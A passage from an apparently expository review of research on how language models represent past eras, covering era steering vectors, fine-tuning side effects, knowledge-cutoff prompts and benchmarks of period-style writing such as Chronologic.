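The researchers conclude that "when" and "how" are tied together in the model, especially for remote eras. A simpler explanation may be that Old English has no word for an iPhone, so a model writing in Old English will rarely mention one, whatever knowledge it is using. Removing the style may return the model to modern English, which has such words. The low leakage in the other cases suggests that the vectors contain something besides style, but the main style directions don't capture all of the style, so some of the remaining effect could still be stylistic.

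The vectors also encode a particular language. When the researchers added the Old English vector to a Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm, the model wrote in Old English. A vector that encoded only the era should have produced Classical Chinese.

An and colleagues nevertheless argue that English and Chinese share one geometry of history, because English vectors also worked in Chinese after a rotation. But they chose the rotation to line the English vectors up with the Chinese ones. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn one set of three vectors into another whenever their lengths and the angles between them match, so the rotated English vectors may have been nearly the same as the Chinese ones.

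### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can shift the era reflected in its answers on other subjects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were the 19th century.

The bird names are better evidence than the era vectors that a model represents an era as a connected whole. The era vectors came from instructions that asked for an entire era, and the time vectors of Nylund and colleagues came from text on every subject in the news. A list of birds contains almost nothing else about the 19th century, so the model must supply the rest. But it could do this through ordinary associations. Old bird names appear in old books, and a model that has learned to continue old books will produce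 other things found in them without representing a date.

The result also does not show how far the shift goes. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on shifted years, the model stated the year they wanted, but it did not choose verb tenses as if that earlier year were the present. The same test would help here, because a model that treated the 19th century as its present should continue "In 1900 there" with "will".

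### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to move a model into an earlier era is to put an earlier knowledge cutoff in the prompt. Gao and colleagues tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* on DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using direct and indirect questions about later events as well as new meanings of words.

| What the model should forget | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
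| A changed fact | In 1970, Greenland is not yet part of the European Economic Community | 82.5% |
| A new meaning | In about 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| An effect of a later event | In 2013, no rule says how often airlines must track planes over oceans, because the rule followed the loss of flight MH370 in 2014 | 19.2% |

The score for meanings is less impressive than it looks, because a definition counted as a success if it moved any distance towards the old meaning. Random changes would do that about half the time.

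The last row is the most direct test of whether a model represents an era as a whole. A model that had fully reverted to what was known in 2013 would lose both the accident and the rule that resulted from it, but these models usually retained such consequences.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* improved results by prompting models to restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, with stricter scoring, this raised success from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o only to think step by step lowered its success to 25%, perhaps because it wrote down later facts and then relied on them.

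The same paper asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. With the basic prompt, the model correctly answered "no" 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. The recall prompts raised the average over all cutoffs from 72% to 90%. But the right answer was always "no", so any prompt that made the model answer "no" more often would also have raised the score.

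How well a prompt suppresses knowledge of later events also depends on the subject. In the forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues, the instruction removed 91% of the advantage gained from knowing the outcomes for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. They suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than other models, although their written reasoning contained slightly fewer references to later events. Reasoning models also do better on Gao and colleagues' indirect questions, so reasoning seems to help a model work out what an earlier answer should be without removing the influence of what it knows.

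### Writing like 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and gave the year of each book in the prompt. A smaller model, trained to date texts by their style, placed most of the continuations in the 21st century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

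Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages made the estimated dates of its writing almost match those of real books. Training a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914 had the same effect, though its writing was less coherent.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose subjects that writers understood differently at the time. Many blamed beriberi on a fungus, for example, and a writer in 1913 imagined sunrise on the Moon as full of colour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini again, on passages about such subjects, and showed expert readers four answers to each question, one from a real book. The readers picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%.

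Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers revealed knowledge of the future while denying it, with remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by a fact the writer should not have known. *CHARM* (2026), a test of models that play historical characters, measures the two skills involved separately. Some of its questions ask whether a character could know about a modern concept, and others ask about the concept directly, without hinting that the character shouldn't know about it.

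Newer models are much better at period style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. The table shows how many years too late a classifier dated their answers on average, how human another classifier rated the writing, and how well longer answers fitted the question and the writer's situation. The last two scores are out of 100, and real answers from the period average 90 for fit.

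| Model | Years too late | Looks human | Fits the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 2.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 23.7 | 71.4 |
| Talkie 1930 13B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 32.1 | 32.9 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 comes closest to the style of a writer of the time, but GPT-6 Astra is better at giving an answer such a writer might have given. GPT-6 Astra still tends towards caricature, with too many *thees* and *thous* and women who are too pious.

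The models use the context in the prompt. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong date and writer for each question, its score for longer answers fell from 68.0 to 54.3. But the score was still high enough to suggest that much of it doesn't depend on representing a particular time and place.

Reasoning models could also recognise many of their own failures. Given a choice between a real passage and one of their own low-scoring answers, they picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. They evidently have knowledge of the period that they don't fully use when writing.

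Removing modern text from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Talkie's base model learned only from text written before 1931, yet the tuned version's answers still sounded 12.6 years too late on average. Its training data probably contains more books from the later decades. A model trained on a century of writing also still has to learn how 1840 differs from 1920.
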